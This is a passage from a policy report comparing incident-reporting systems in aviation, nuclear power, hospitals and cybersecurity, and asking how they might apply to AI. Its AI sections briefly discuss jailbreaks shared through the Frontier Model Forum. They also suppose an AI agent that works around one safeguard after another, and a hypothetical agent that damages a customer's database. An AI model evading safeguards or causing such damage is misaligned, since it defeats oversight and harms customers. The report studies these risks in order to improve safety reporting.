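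The helicopter was flying down Route 4, a corridor along the Potomac River with a maximum altitude of 200 feet in that area. The jet was about to land on runway 33, and planes landing on that runway descend across the route. A helicopter at 200 feet above the eastern bank would pass only about 75 feet below a plane on the normal descent path, and closer if it flew further out over the water. Anyone who had the charts and knew the normal descent path could have worked this out even if there had never been a near miss.

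FlightGlobal reported from the preliminary findings that the Black Hawk was at about 300 feet, above the limit. This was not unusual. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation of the investigation's safety data to the board, Price (2026) said that 49% of helicopters on Route 4 had exceeded its altitude limits at least once.

There were plenty of records of planes and helicopters coming close to each other near the airport. How many depends on the source:

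| Source | What it counted | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by pilots, controllers and others | Close calls that somebody chose, or was required, to report | More than 18 a year |
| Collision-avoidance systems on aircraft | Alarms telling a pilot to climb or descend | 15 a month |
| FAA risk-assessment software | Aircraft within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month |
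| FAA radar analysis | Aircraft within 1,000 feet of each other | 65.6 a month |
| FAA radar analysis | Aircraft within 500 feet of each other | 5.6 a month |

Soon after the crash, the NTSB reported 15,214 "close proximity events". Daleo, writing in *Flying* magazine, says they occurred from October 2021 to December 2024 and that 85 were extremely close. The total averages 390 a month over those 39 months, which matches the figure from the FAA's software. Price told the board that early and later estimates from ASIAS conflicted, and that there was no standard definition of a close encounter. The 15,214 events should not all be called near misses, because a pilot who can see a helicopter almost a mile away may be in no danger. But even the strictest count in the table comes to about 67 encounters a year within 500 feet. If every written report had described one of those, the reports would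 still have captured only about a quarter of them.

The NTSB asked each organisation whether it had recognised the danger before the crash. The answers show how information got lost at almost every stage.

The Army had no record of near misses or hazards in the area. Defence policy required it to analyse flight data from its helicopters for safety, but it did not do so because nobody had funded the work. The helicopter operators did not know that they had been setting off collision alarms in other aircraft.

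PSA had self-reporting, flight-data analysis and access to ASIAS, but had not identified a heightened risk. One reason was that collision-avoidance systems don't tell pilots to climb or descend when the plane is below 900 feet, so there was no such alarm to record where the helicopter route crossed the landing path. The systems do give a milder warning at lower altitudes, but about half of the airliners using the airport were not set up to save it for analysis. ASIAS had detected some risk near two bridges further away but could not detect what was happening closer in. The controllers' union, which reviewed reports from pilots and controllers, had spotted nothing either, and it had no sharing agreement with any military operator.

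The FAA had the best data, since its software was recording hundreds of encounters a month. In 2022 it introduced a process for investigating such patterns, stopped after three months to revise it, and still had no date for using it nationally when the NTSB finished its report. Price also found that before the accident the FAA was not using some of its systems to track close encounters. A working group on helicopters had proposed changes to make Route 4 safer, but nobody adopted them. Staff in the FAA's air traffic organisation feared retaliation for raising safety problems, a fear that witnesses in the TWA case had described half a century earlier.

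In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB cited the FAA's failure to review the helicopter routes and the available data, and the FAA's failure to act on recommendations. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told FlightGlobal that "there clearly were indicators" from which somebody could have spotted a trend.

The danger was harder to recognize at the time than it seems in hindsight. Controllers at the airport routinely let helicopter pilots keep themselves clear of planes by sight, so close encounters were part of normal operations, and thousands had passed without a collision. No US airline crash had killed a planeload of passengers since 2009. An official could have taken 390 encounters a month as proof that the procedure worked.

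A duty to act could have addressed this by requiring a named official to investigate the encounters once they passed a set number, then either change the route or explain in writing why it was safe. This would not have helped with the Army's missing data, and the FAA would first have had to define a close encounter. A badly chosen threshold could also have left the official reviewing too many harmless cases. But changing the route was not difficult. The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the crash and removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025, three days after the NTSB called for its closure whenever planes were using the runway.

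The final report makes 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Some deal with sharing and analyzing safety data. The FAA is free to reject any of them.

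## What happened when medicine and nuclear power adopted reporting?

American nuclear operators began sharing reports of failures after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Hospitals adopted incident reporting about twenty years later, modeling it on aviation and nuclear power. Nuclear plants now have fewer close calls than they used to, although people disagree about how much of the decline is due to sharing reports. In hospitals, staff reports miss most of the harm to patients, and few reports lead to any change.

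### A warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost the flow of water to a steam generator, which carries heat away from the reactor. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, recalls in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened to let out the excess pressure. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water kept escaping.

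The water level in one tank was rising, which normally means that the system holds too much water, so the crew mistakenly cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost coolant. After about twenty minutes they realised that the valve was open and stopped the leak with another valve. According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, the plant was new and still working up to full power, so its core was producing little heat and came to no harm.

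Three Mile Island's second reactor, in Pennsylvania, was nearly identical to the one in Ohio and came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. Its accident began at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979 with what John Kemeny, who chaired the presidential inquiry, calls a small and unimportant malfunction (Kemeny 1979, *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*). The reactor lost its feedwater, the relief valve stuck open, and the operators cut back the emergency water for the same reason as the crew in Ohio. This time the reactor had been running near full power, and more than two hours passed before anyone closed off the leak. About half of the core melted.

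In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote two memos to a manager, Jim Taylor. He warned that the Davis-Besse operators had cut the emergency water too early and that the same mistake at full power could damage the core. He wanted the company to send its customers new instructions. Another employee, J. F. Walters, had already turned down a similar suggestion from a colleague because he thought the crew had responded correctly. Managers passed the disagreement around the company and still had not settled it when the accident happened, thirteen months after Dunn's first memo. The Kemeny Commission (1979) took the memos as exhibits and questioned Dunn and Taylor that July.

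By then newspapers were reporting that Babcock & Wilcox's analyses might have prevented the accident, or made it much less severe, if they had reached other plants in time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, examined this claim in *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*. The NRC also investigated whether the company had complied with its legal duty to report. In November 1979 the company widened its reporting procedures to include matters with "safety implications".

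Before Flight 514 crashed near Dulles, United had likewise warned only its own crews. United had no accepted way to alert other airlines, whereas Babcock & Wilcox knew who owned its reactors and could have written to them, but it had nobody responsible for deciding whether Dunn was right.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The scholar Joseph Rees identified learning from experience as one of four themes in the Kemeny Commission's recommendations, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. At the end of 1979, the utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that they fund.

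When something goes wrong at a nuclear plant, the plant reports it to INPO, whose engineers pick out the events that could happen elsewhere and send recommendations to every operator. Teams that include staff from other plants also inspect each site every few years, check whether it has acted on the recommendations, and grade it. In the economic models of sharing discussed earlier, a company can quietly stop contributing while still using what others send. Inspections make this harder, because experienced operators walking around a plant can spot failures that it didn't report.

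The grades have consequences. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, INPO shows chief executives a ranking of their companies' performance, from best to worst, in a closed session at its annual conference for the industry's top executives. The utilities' mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a badly run plant costs its owner more to insure even before an accident.

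Executives put up with this because they saw their companies as "hostages of each other", a phrase Rees took as the title of his 1994 book. Another bad accident at any plant could have turned the public and the government against all of them. Most utilities at the time were also regional monopolies, which probably helped, because they could teach another utility to run its reactor safely without losing customers.

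### How close did an event come to an accident?

INPO's engineers have to judge which events matter. The NRC tries to measure their importance through its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, which dates from 1979 and calculates how likely an event was to end in reactor core damage.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a reactor has lost its outside electricity supply and can still cool its core if either its emergency generators or a steam-driven pump works. The generators fail one time in 100 and the pump one time in 50, independently of each other. The chance that both fail is 1/100 × 1/50, or one in 5,000. This is the conditional probability of core damage, meaning the probability given that the power is out. If the pump were out for repair, the probability would be one in 100. Core damage would be fifty times more likely in the second case, though the operators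 might notice no difference between the two power cuts.

The NRC's analysts do this with a computer model of each plant, which covers far more combinations of failures. They enter whatever failed as failed and assign each remaining safeguard a probability of failing. On 24 July 2024, for example, Unit 1 of the South Texas Project lost its outside power. The reactor shut down automatically, and the emergency generators and backup pumps started. Hunter (2025), in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, puts the probability of core damage, given this event, at 4 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 250,000.

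When a part is broken while the plant runs normally, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over the time it lasted. A relief valve at the same South Texas reactor failed to open in October 2024, and Hunter's *Final ASP Analysis* (2025) estimates that the fault added 3 × 10⁻⁶ to this probability.

An event usually counts as a precursor if the figure is at least one in a million, but some plants have a higher threshold for events that disturb them while they are running. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 scored 6 in a million, more than the South Texas power cut, but did not count because Waterford's threshold is 18 in a million. The number of precursors is therefore a rough guide, and engineers can learn more from the probabilities themselves.

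The NRC identifies precursors mainly from operators' event reports. It received 165 reports in 2024, screened out 141 and analysed the other 24, of which nine proved to be precursors. It identified a tenth precursor, the failure of an emergency generator during a test at Waterford, from an inspection finding. The operator had filed no event report about that failure.

### Why did nuclear power become safer?

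The NRC identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten years since the programme began. An earlier NRC report listed 138 for the decade it covered. According to that report, the last event with at least a one-in-a-thousand probability of core damage was in 2002, again at Davis-Besse. Leaking acid had eaten deep into the reactor's steel lid, even though INPO had been inspecting plants for two decades.

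Hunter finds no statistically significant trend in the overall rate within the latest decade and takes this as a sign that operators' risk management and the NRC's oversight are working. The data are consistent with that explanation but can't prove it, and the NRC is partly assessing its own performance. The overall rate also doesn't show that two power losses account for about 65% of the risk from all 74 precursors, or that 16 precursors in the latest three years involved emergency generators, which equals the record.

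Rees, whose evidence includes well over a hundred interviews, gives INPO much of the credit for the improvement after Three Mile Island. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits tougher regulation and enforcement after the accident, and the anti-nuclear movement, whose activists learned enough engineering and law to find the faults in particular plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) says that NRC interventions restored a good safety culture at several troubled plants. That praise is more credible because the report also criticizes the NRC, saying that the agency's own staff may be at least as afraid to raise problems as the workers at those plants were.

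In the 1990s POGO, a group that monitors the US government, complained in *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had yet to verify 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators claimed to have made.

Utilities set up INPO at about the same time as the NRC tightened its rules and plants retrained their operators. No group of American reactors got one of these changes without the others, so any division of the credit would be a guess. INPO has also always worked alongside a regulator that could shut a plant down, so its record is weak evidence for what an industry body could do alone.

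### How much harm do hospital reports capture?

In its 1999 report *To Err Is Human*, the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, urged hospitals to use incident reporting. Typically, a nurse who sees that something has gone wrong fills in a form, and the hospital's safety staff decide whether to investigate. Researchers need a separate count of the harm to find out what such a system misses.

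For *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) examined 795 patient records from October 2004 at three large American hospitals with well-established safety programmes. Trained reviewers searched the records for "triggers", such as an abnormal test result or a dose of an antidote, and looked more closely wherever they found one. A doctor then confirmed whether medical care had harmed the patient.

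This method found 354 cases of harm. An automated search of discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' own reporting systems found four. Staff had reported about 1% of the 393 total cases.

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) studied a national sample covering many more hospitals in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). The sample was 780 randomly chosen patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, who had left hospital in October 2008. Doctors reviewed the records that suggested possible harm and identified 302 harmful events. The inspector general then asked the hospitals whether anyone had reported each event, and 189 hospitals answered about 293 of them.

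All 189 hospitals had a reporting system, but those systems captured only 40 of the events, or 14%, and just two of the 18 that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The true capture rate may be somewhat higher, because the inspector general requested the reports about two years later and some hospitals may have lost them or withheld them for fear of lawsuits.

The low rate is worrying because hospitals missed many preventable events that they could have learned from. Nearly half of the harm in the 2008 sample was preventable, according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*. Even if all 40 captured events had been preventable, the hospitals would have captured at most about a third of the preventable ones.

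*Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* found that fear of punishment was a major deterrent to reporting, along with heavy workloads. But the administrators in the 2012 study thought that for 62% of all the events, staff had not seen anything that needed reporting, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake or because the complication was so common. Staff had reported every fall in the sample but only one of 17 events involving catheters, which cause infections and other problems that develop more slowly. Promising not to punish staff would do little to make them report harm they don't recognise.

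Reporting was also only the first step. Hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 captured events and changed a policy after five.

HHS OIG repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018 and published the results in 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had captured 94 of 266 events and missed 49%, and the inspector general couldn't tell whether they had captured the rest. The capture rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier 14%, because it also includes events that hospitals picked up by other means. Most of the captured events had turned up in reviews of medical records or through live monitoring of patients. Among 48 captured events with enough information to judge, hospitals had investigated 17, and only 11 had led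 to improvements.

Legal duties to report did not solve underreporting either. Some American states require hospitals to report certain harms to the government. In *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting Systems*, HHS OIG estimated that 12% of harmful events nationally met those requirements, but that hospitals reported only 1% of all harmful events. Most of the missing reports were never made because the hospital's own system had not picked up the event.

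It is unclear whether reporting has made patients safer. Medical care harmed 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients in October 2008 and about a quarter in October 2018, a small change for a decade when reporting systems were widespread. Harm might have risen without them, and two monthly samples can't rule that out. *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians* describes a "significant lack of data" to show that reporting has led to improvement, but this isn't evidence that reporting has failed.

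### What did health care leave out?

In *The problem with incident reporting* (2015), Carl Macrae, a psychologist who studies safety, argues that health care copied aviation's practice of collecting reports without the investigations that make them useful. He treats a report as a prompt to find out what happened. First accounts are short and often wrong, so he sees little point in demanding longer forms or more elaborate categories. If a patient receives a drug meant for somebody else, that alone is reason enough to investigate.

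Hospitals and health services instead tended to celebrate large numbers of reports. England's national system had collected 1.7 million, about a fifth of which involved patients falling. Macrae thinks hospitals could count common falls in other ways and keep the reporting system for serious or surprising events. He points out that repeated reports of the same problem suggest a hospital reports well but learns little from the reports. In many hospitals, staff also submit incident reports to their own managers, who may filter out bad news or use it to discipline people, whereas airlines usually have reports handled by a separate safety team that answers to the board.

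He argues his case in the article without testing it, and he had advised the parliamentary inquiry that recommended an independent investigator for the English health service. He also makes aviation sound more orderly than it is. Before the Potomac collision, the FAA was recording hundreds of close encounters a month without investigating the pattern.

Health care did investigate some incidents. Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2016), in *The problem with root cause analysis*, discuss a method of investigating serious incidents that health systems around the world took from high-risk industries, and they are not satisfied with how it has worked. But the figures from American hospitals, where few captured events led to any change, fit Macrae's main complaint. *Incident reporting and patient safety* takes a similar view, that analysing a few incidents thoroughly is probably worth more than looking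 quickly at many.

England has since moved in this direction. An independent body began investigating serious patient safety problems in 2017, and the health service has replaced its national reporting system with one called Learn from Patient Safety Events. The same problem could still recur if hospitals lack the staff to follow up on reports.

### Where does AI fit?

Nuclear power and medicine differ in ways that affect whether reporting is likely to work. AI developers are more like nuclear operators, and the people and businesses that use AI are more like hospitals, but neither resemblance is close.

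| | Nuclear operators | Hospitals | Frontier AI developers | AI users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number and similarity | Few, with similar plants | Thousands, with very varied work | Few, with broadly similar models | Millions, with every kind of use |
| Ability to investigate | Strong: engineers, INPO and the NRC | Uneven, and swamped by reports | Good records, but behaviour is hard to explain | Weak: most see only what the system did |
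| Pressure to act | Strong: the NRC, INPO and insurers | Often left to the hospital | Depends on the law and the company | Can stop using a system but seldom repair it |

There are few enough leading AI developers that their chief executives could meet in one room, as those of INPO's members do, and a weakness in one company's agents may well exist in another's. But unlike the old utilities, AI developers compete for the same customers, so one could benefit from a rival's accident. They would have reason to police one another only if they expected a disaster at one company to bring down the rest.

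AI incidents are harder to investigate than nuclear ones, even for a developer with complete logs. An engineer can take a stuck valve apart, but often nobody can say why a model acted as it did. Precursor analysis would be harder still, because it needs a failure rate for each remaining safeguard. Nuclear engineers have decades of data on generators and pumps, but AI developers have no such history for their safeguards. An AI agent that has found a way around one safeguard may also look for a way around the next, so a developer can't safely multiply the probabilities as if the failures were independent. The developer could still record which safeguards were left when an event stopped, which would at least distinguish an agent stopped by the first of five safeguards from one stopped by the last.

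Users of AI systems are in a worse position than hospitals. A business may never learn that its system has given bad advice or wrongly rejected an applicant, because such harm, like a slow infection, is harder to notice than a fall. If the business does notice, it usually has to rely on the developer to find the cause and change the model. The developer may have no way to learn of the harm unless the business reports it. A law that requires developers to report accidents will therefore miss many that happen when customers use their systems, much as American states never learned of harm that hospitals had not noticed.

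## What has information sharing achieved in cybersecurity?

American companies have exchanged security warnings through ISACs since 1999, and the federal government has run an automated exchange since 2016. Some users say the warnings help them, but inspectors have measured only how much people share, not how many attacks the sharing prevents. The best evidence that disclosure reduces harm comes from laws that require companies to tell customers about stolen data, though the effect of those laws is small.

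### How an ISAC works

Arnold and Toner suggested ISACs as a model for AI. Most ISACs serve a single industry, such as banking or electricity. Members agree to keep what they receive confidential.

Suppose a bank's employees receive an email with a fake invoice that installs malicious software. The bank sends its ISAC the sender's address, a digital fingerprint of the file and the address of the server the software contacts. Security staff call these details indicators. An analyst at the ISAC checks them, removes the bank's name, looks for similar reports from other members and sends an alert. Other banks load the indicators into their filters, which block the same email.

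Each alert carries a label from the Traffic Light Protocol. Recipients may not share a red alert. They may share an amber alert with colleagues and clients who need it, a green one with others in their field, and a clear one with anyone. The labels have no legal force of their own, so the system depends on members trusting one another.

### What does the 2015 Act protect?

The bank's lawyers might worry that sharing the indicators would expose it to a lawsuit. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015 partly to remove this worry. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), by the inspectors general of seven federal bodies, explains that the Act protects private companies from liability if they follow its procedures for sharing. They must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat.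 The Act also lets competitors exchange threat information without breaking antitrust law, exempts what companies send the government from freedom of information requests, and limits how regulators can use it against them.

These protections cover threat indicators and defensive measures, such as a way to block an attack. They don't excuse the bank's own negligence, so customers can still sue it if weak security let the attacker in. The Act would be unlikely to protect an AI company that reported its chatbot's dangerous medical advice, because nobody had attacked a computer system. It's less clear whether the Act would protect a company that reported its AI agent had broken into another company's network. The Act's definition of a threat covers unauthorised efforts to harm an information system, but it was presumably written with human attackers in mind.

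Congress has let the Act lapse twice, during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). As of late November 2026, it was in force but due to expire on 11 December. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it to 2035. Thirty-five business associations support the extension, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on free speech (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)). Companies therefore can't be sure the protection will still exist when they next have something to share.

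### What did inspectors find?

The Act also required the Department of Homeland Security to set up a way for companies to send threat information to the government. The department's cyber agency, CISA, built Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that passes threat indicators between computers in real time and hides who supplied them. The department's inspector general (DHS OIG) examined AIS in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

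| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The volume of sharing depended much more on a few large contributors than on the number of participants. Half the participants left in 2021, but the volume fell by less than a fifth. The volume fell by more than 90% the next year, because one federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing.

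Most of the recovery in 2024 came from a single cybersecurity platform, which joined that March. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the collection for federal agencies. The total adds these collections together, so it probably counts many indicators twice. Without this platform, the total would have been about 1.5 million.

More indicators would not necessarily improve protection. DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress in improving the quality of the information. CISA officials later told inspectors that participants could handle the volume but struggled to pick out what mattered to their industry, and that some avoided uncategorised indicators. CISA has since added a score to help them filter indicators. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run.

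The inspectors asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied. All ten were private organisations that found the service useful, but participants who valued it were probably more likely to reply.

AIS is also a poor guide to how well ISACs work. Some ISACs take part in it and can pass its warnings to their members, so the number of participants understates how many organisations benefit. A company that leaves may have found a better source of warnings. Still, free access and legal protection were not enough to keep most participants.

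### Does compulsory disclosure work better?

Breach-notification laws require companies to tell people when someone may have stolen their personal data. California's took effect in 2003, and most other states followed over the next few years. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used these different starting dates to estimate the laws' effect in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011).

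"Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?" used identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to compare changes in states that adopted such a law with changes over the same period in states that had not yet adopted one. This comparison rules out permanent differences between states and nationwide trends as explanations. On average, the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1%. Company breaches caused at most about 35% of known identity thefts, so overall identity theft would have fallen by at most about 2%.

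Many victims never complain to the commission, so its figures miss many cases of identity theft. The laws may also have made victims more aware of identity theft and more likely to complain, which would hide some of the benefit. National companies that improved their security because of California's law would have protected customers in other states too, which would also make the effect look smaller. But some states introduced other protections against identity theft around the same time, which could make notification look more effective than it was.

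Notification could help in two ways. Companies may spend more on security to avoid an embarrassing announcement, and warned customers can watch their accounts or block new loans in their name. The study can't show how much each contributed. Warnings would often help less after AI accidents, since a person who learns that an algorithm wrongly rejected her job application last year may have no way to undo the harm.

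Congress went further in 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which requires companies to report serious attacks to CISA. The rule CISA proposed in April 2024 would give them 72 hours to report an attack once they reasonably believe it has happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA estimates the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*.

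More than four years after the law passed, none of them has to report under it yet. CISA missed its September 2026 target for publishing the final rule and sent it to the White House for review on 1 October. The review had not finished by late November, and National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027. Meanwhile, CISA has expanded its existing reporting form to collect more detail about attackers' techniques (Mascellino 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

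CIRCIA requires companies to report substantial cyber incidents. CISA can subpoena a company that fails to report, but nobody can use a report as evidence in a lawsuit against the company that filed it. The requirement covers only incidents that actually put systems or information in jeopardy, so the government will still depend on voluntary reports to learn about most near misses.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

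A report filed within 72 hours can't explain much about why an attack succeeded. In 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled on the NTSB, to investigate major incidents and publish what it learned. Its members came from government and private companies, and it had no power to compel anyone to give evidence.

The Board's first report, in 2022, was about Log4j, a free software component with a flaw that let attackers take over computers. The Board warned that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer. Its second report was about Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who broke into large companies with fairly simple tricks such as taking over employees' phone numbers. The Board urged companies to stop relying on login codes sent by text message.

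The third report, published in April 2024, covered an intrusion in which Chinese hackers read the emails of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. The hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge the credentials needed to open the accounts. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had published an explanation of how the hackers probably got the key, then realised that it had no evidence for this explanation. It corrected the statement only in March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it.

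An ISAC alert could have told other companies how to detect the hackers, but it probably wouldn't have revealed this. The investigation also seems to have had some effect on Microsoft. A month after the report, the company announced it would tie part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security, though it had begun a wider security programme before the Board finished its investigation.

The Board depended on the cooperation of the companies it investigated, and some of its members worked for those companies' competitors. It was also easy to shut down because it rested on an executive order, whereas Congress made the NTSB independent by law. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all the Board's members, along with those of the department's other advisory committees, while the Board was investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies. A similar board for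 AI would have the same weakness if it rested on an executive order.

### An ISAC for AI

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Department of Homeland Security set up an AI-ISAC to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, it would be the first ISAC not tied to a particular sector. The center had not opened by February 2026, when a senior CISA official described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and could not give a completion date (Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026)).

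Some people doubt that AI needs a separate ISAC. IT-ISAC, the existing ISAC for information technology companies, argues for using existing ISACs in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, likewise told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting new institutions. Both speak for organisations that already run sharing channels, so they have an interest in the answer. But members of an ISAC need time to learn whether they can trust one another, and a new body would have to build that trust from nothing.

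The government launched a different exchange, Gold Eagle, in July 2026 to deal with the many software flaws that advanced AI models can now find. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, participants report flaws voluntarily, and Gold Eagle checks the reports, removes duplicates and helps get the rest to whoever can fix the software. Industry groups told Congress that Gold Eagle depends on the 2015 Act, so another lapse of the Act could disrupt the exchange.

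The AI-ISAC would cover security threats, and Gold Eagle covers faults in software that an AI model has examined. Neither project is meant for AI accidents in general, so a hospital whose diagnostic system kept missing cancers would have no obvious reason to contact either one.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Leading AI developers already have a private arrangement of their own. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that they support, announced in March 2025 that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

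- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards;
- threats, such as people trying to steal or manipulate a model;
- capabilities of concern, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

Recipients may use the information only for safety and security purposes, such as testing models or improving safeguards. This restriction is meant to stop a company from using a competitor's warning to build a better product.

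Little is public about the agreement's results. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* confirmed that members had exchanged information in these categories, including collections of jailbreaks. That May, the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) claimed that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". It gave no number of reports and described no specific case, so outsiders can't check the claim or tell whether all six companies contribute. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, had earlier assessed AI companies and reported that the details of how the agreement was used were unclear. It also found no public evidence that xAI, which is not a member, systematically shares such information with other companies. The Forum plans to invite other developers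 to take part.

### Why are warnings easier to share than failures?

If an AI developer discovers that criminals are using a particular jailbreak, it can send the prompt to its competitors, who can test their own models with it the same day. The developer can blame the criminals and need not reveal much about how it trains its models. Its competitors have a reason to send similar warnings in return, since the same criminals may target them all.

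Now suppose one of its agents damages a customer's database because an engineer gave it too much access and a manager ignored two alerts. A useful account has to include the engineer's decision and the ignored alerts, but those details would also be the most useful to the customer's lawyers. Removing names would not help much, because with only six companies in the group, the others could probably guess whose agent it was. If they couldn't, the account might have lost the details that made it useful. The other companies also can't load the lesson into a filter. Someone at each company has to work out whether it gives agents too much access, and then persuade a manager to change that.

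The Forum's agreement could cover part of this story, perhaps as a vulnerability or a dangerous capability, but its published examples involve attacks and what models can do, not mistakes by a developer's staff. In its May 2026 brief, the Forum argues that voluntary channels are generally better than mandatory reporting for near misses and other early warnings. It fears that companies will share less if sharing triggers a duty to report to a regulator.

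That fear is reasonable, though a strict reporting law would bind the Forum's own members. Voluntary channels also have a problem, as AIS shows, because participants can leave whenever they like.

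## What records of AI accidents exist, and what do they miss?

Developers keep private what they share through the Frontier Model Forum, so the public learns about most AI accidents from the press, the courts or the people harmed. Two public collections gather these accounts. Editors choose the cases in the AI Incident Database by hand, while the OECD uses software to find cases in the news. American regulators require companies to report incidents involving automated driving and medical devices.

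### From news story to database entry

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes the database, which is modelled on the NTSB's accident database and on CVE, a public list that numbers known software flaws. McGregor wanted people who build AI products to be able to look up past failures. Someone designing a translation feature, for example, could read about a social media user who was arrested after software translated "good morning" as "attack them".

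Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and an editor decides whether to admit it. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give editors five questions to ask:

- Did a specific event happen?
- Can the editor identify an AI system?
- Did the AI help cause the event, so that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it?
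- Did it cause harm, or come credibly close?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

In Incident 2, for example, a robot at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. According to one headline, 54 workers were treated, and according to another, 24 were sent to hospital, so an editor had to recognise that both articles were about the same accident. The database files them under one number with its own title and summary. Editors do this matching by hand, although Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, have tested software that suggests likely matches.

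Under the 2026 rules, an editor could easily establish the event and the harm but might be unsure whether AI was involved. One article attributes the accident to "an automated machine" and the other to a robot, and neither necessarily uses AI. The entry would also be of limited use to another warehouse because its summary records how many workers went to hospital, but not why the robot hit the can or why the can was within its reach. The editors record allegations without investigating them.

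The database accepts near misses, but only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously, the event counts when a worker cuts the power, but usually not when the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. This rule keeps out thousands of routine shutdowns. It would probably also exclude an event in which three built-in safeguards failed and the fourth worked, even though engineers would learn more from it than from many of the accidents in the database.

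Editors also normally exclude mistakes that occur only in testing. They can file a risk that has not yet led to a known event as an "issue", roughly what this report calls a hazard. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed this category after a backlog of such reports built up. At least nine of these reports were about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints, but the editors knew of no Palestinian whom the system had misidentified.

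### The OECD's automated monitor

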